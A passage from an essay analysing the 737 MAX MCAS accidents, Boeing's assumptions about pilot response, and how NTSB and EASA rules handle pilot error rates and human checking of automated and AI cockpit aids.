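- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
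- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

The assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. It relied on them to classify the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the equipment's safety requirements would be. In effect, Boeing treated the conditional error probability as low enough to leave out of the calculation.

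Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator, which moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might trigger MCAS, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause.

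### What the crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning. The captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the first officer asked the controller what altitude the radar showed. All this happened before MCAS first acted. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and it acted again. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

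The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. After several nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches, turned the system back on, saw the problem return and used the switches again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and flew to their destination using manual trim.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, also seem to have used the cutout switches. But they had not fully corrected the stabilizer first, so they had to keep pulling back on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder shows two short electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably no longer in cutout. MCAS then activated again. Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual telling pilots to leave the switches in cutout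 for the rest of the flight.

These crews were all fighting the automation rather than trusting it too much, so this was not automation bias. They struggled to work out which of several problems to deal with first. The NTSB compares the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognize that blocked speed sensors were the cause.

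### Why a test with one clear fault could not supply the number

A conditional error probability applies only to a stated situation. Boeing's simulator test could have shown how often pilots respond correctly when the stabilizer moves and nothing else is wrong, but the assessment required the rate when the column is also shaking and the speed and altitude readings disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of pilots respond correctly in the simple case and 50 per cent in the complicated one. Testing 1,000 pilots on the simple case would give a very precise estimate of the 95 per cent rate, but it would not measure the 50 per cent rate that the assessment required.

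The 1998 NASA experiment with the false fire message has a similar limit. Everything else in that cockpit was normal, so the 100 per cent shutdown rate may not apply to a false fire message that arrives with five other alerts. Pilots might follow that message more readily because they have no time to check it, or set it aside because another warning looks more urgent.

Scoring would have been a problem too, because both the Ethiopian crew and the Lion Air crew that landed safely would probably have passed a test based only on whether they used the cutout switches. The outcome also depended on when they used the switches, how far out of position the stabilizer was and whether they left the switches alone afterwards. MCAS also moved the stabilizer in bursts, whereas Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer by its continuous movement. This difference may have made the problem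 harder to identify, though the NTSB did not test this.

The accidents do not give an error rate for real operations either. The NTSB found that on all three flights the crew responded differently from how Boeing had assumed. Three out of three would give an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 29 to 100 per cent, but investigators studied these flights because of the crashes. A flight whose crew met the same fault and dealt with it at once would have attracted much less attention.

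A better test would feed a false sensor reading into the simulator and let all its effects follow. Doubts about the simulator's realism would remain, but the test would at least present the right situation.

### What regulators ask for

When the NTSB reported, US rules required warnings to help the crew identify a problem and decide what to do, even when several alerts appeared together. Manufacturers had to design controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. If they could show they had done this, FAA guidance let them assume that pilots would respond appropriately to a failure. Manufacturers had to meet numerical safety requirements for the equipment but did not have to measure how often pilots made errors.

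A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded in 2002 that no method was available to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019. It recommended that the FAA develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots' responses and then write those tools into its regulations and guidance. It also wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure. The NTSB was asking for evidence in place of assumptions, but it did not require that evidence to be an error rate.

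The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now writing rules for AI. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance on more advanced automation, including operations where the human is remote or absent.

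In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says regulators should ask whether the evidence for a system covers abnormal conditions, how the system handles alerts and overrides, and whether the human's expected role is realistic when things go wrong. EASA acknowledges that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. These are the right questions for automation bias, but in this paper EASA neither sets a maximum error rate nor asks applicants to measure error rates.

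The missing rate matters more because EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That is reasonable only if the verification happens. In the second W/PANES experiment, students told to check every directive still followed 55 per cent of the false ones. Professionals may do much better, but a rule that relies on their checking should require some evidence that they do it.

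Developers offer a similar reassurance. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and that was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition. Its maker says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The airline pilots in the 1994 route experiment also made the final choice, and four of the ten who automatically received the poor route chose it.

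Regulators have practical reasons not to demand a precise rate. A crew can be tested on its first encounter with a failure only once, and crews are expensive to test. A manufacturer would need 36 crews in a row without an error to show, with the usual exact confidence interval, that fewer than one crew in ten errs, and 368 to show that fewer than one in a hundred does.

Disproving a bad assumption about how crews will respond takes far fewer crews. If half of all crews fail to respond as the manufacturer expects, a realistic trial with five crews has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that fails. Five successes would not prove the design safe, because the error rate could still be as high as 52 per cent. But a regulator could require such a trial, with all the alerts that a real failure would set off, without first deciding what error rate is acceptable.
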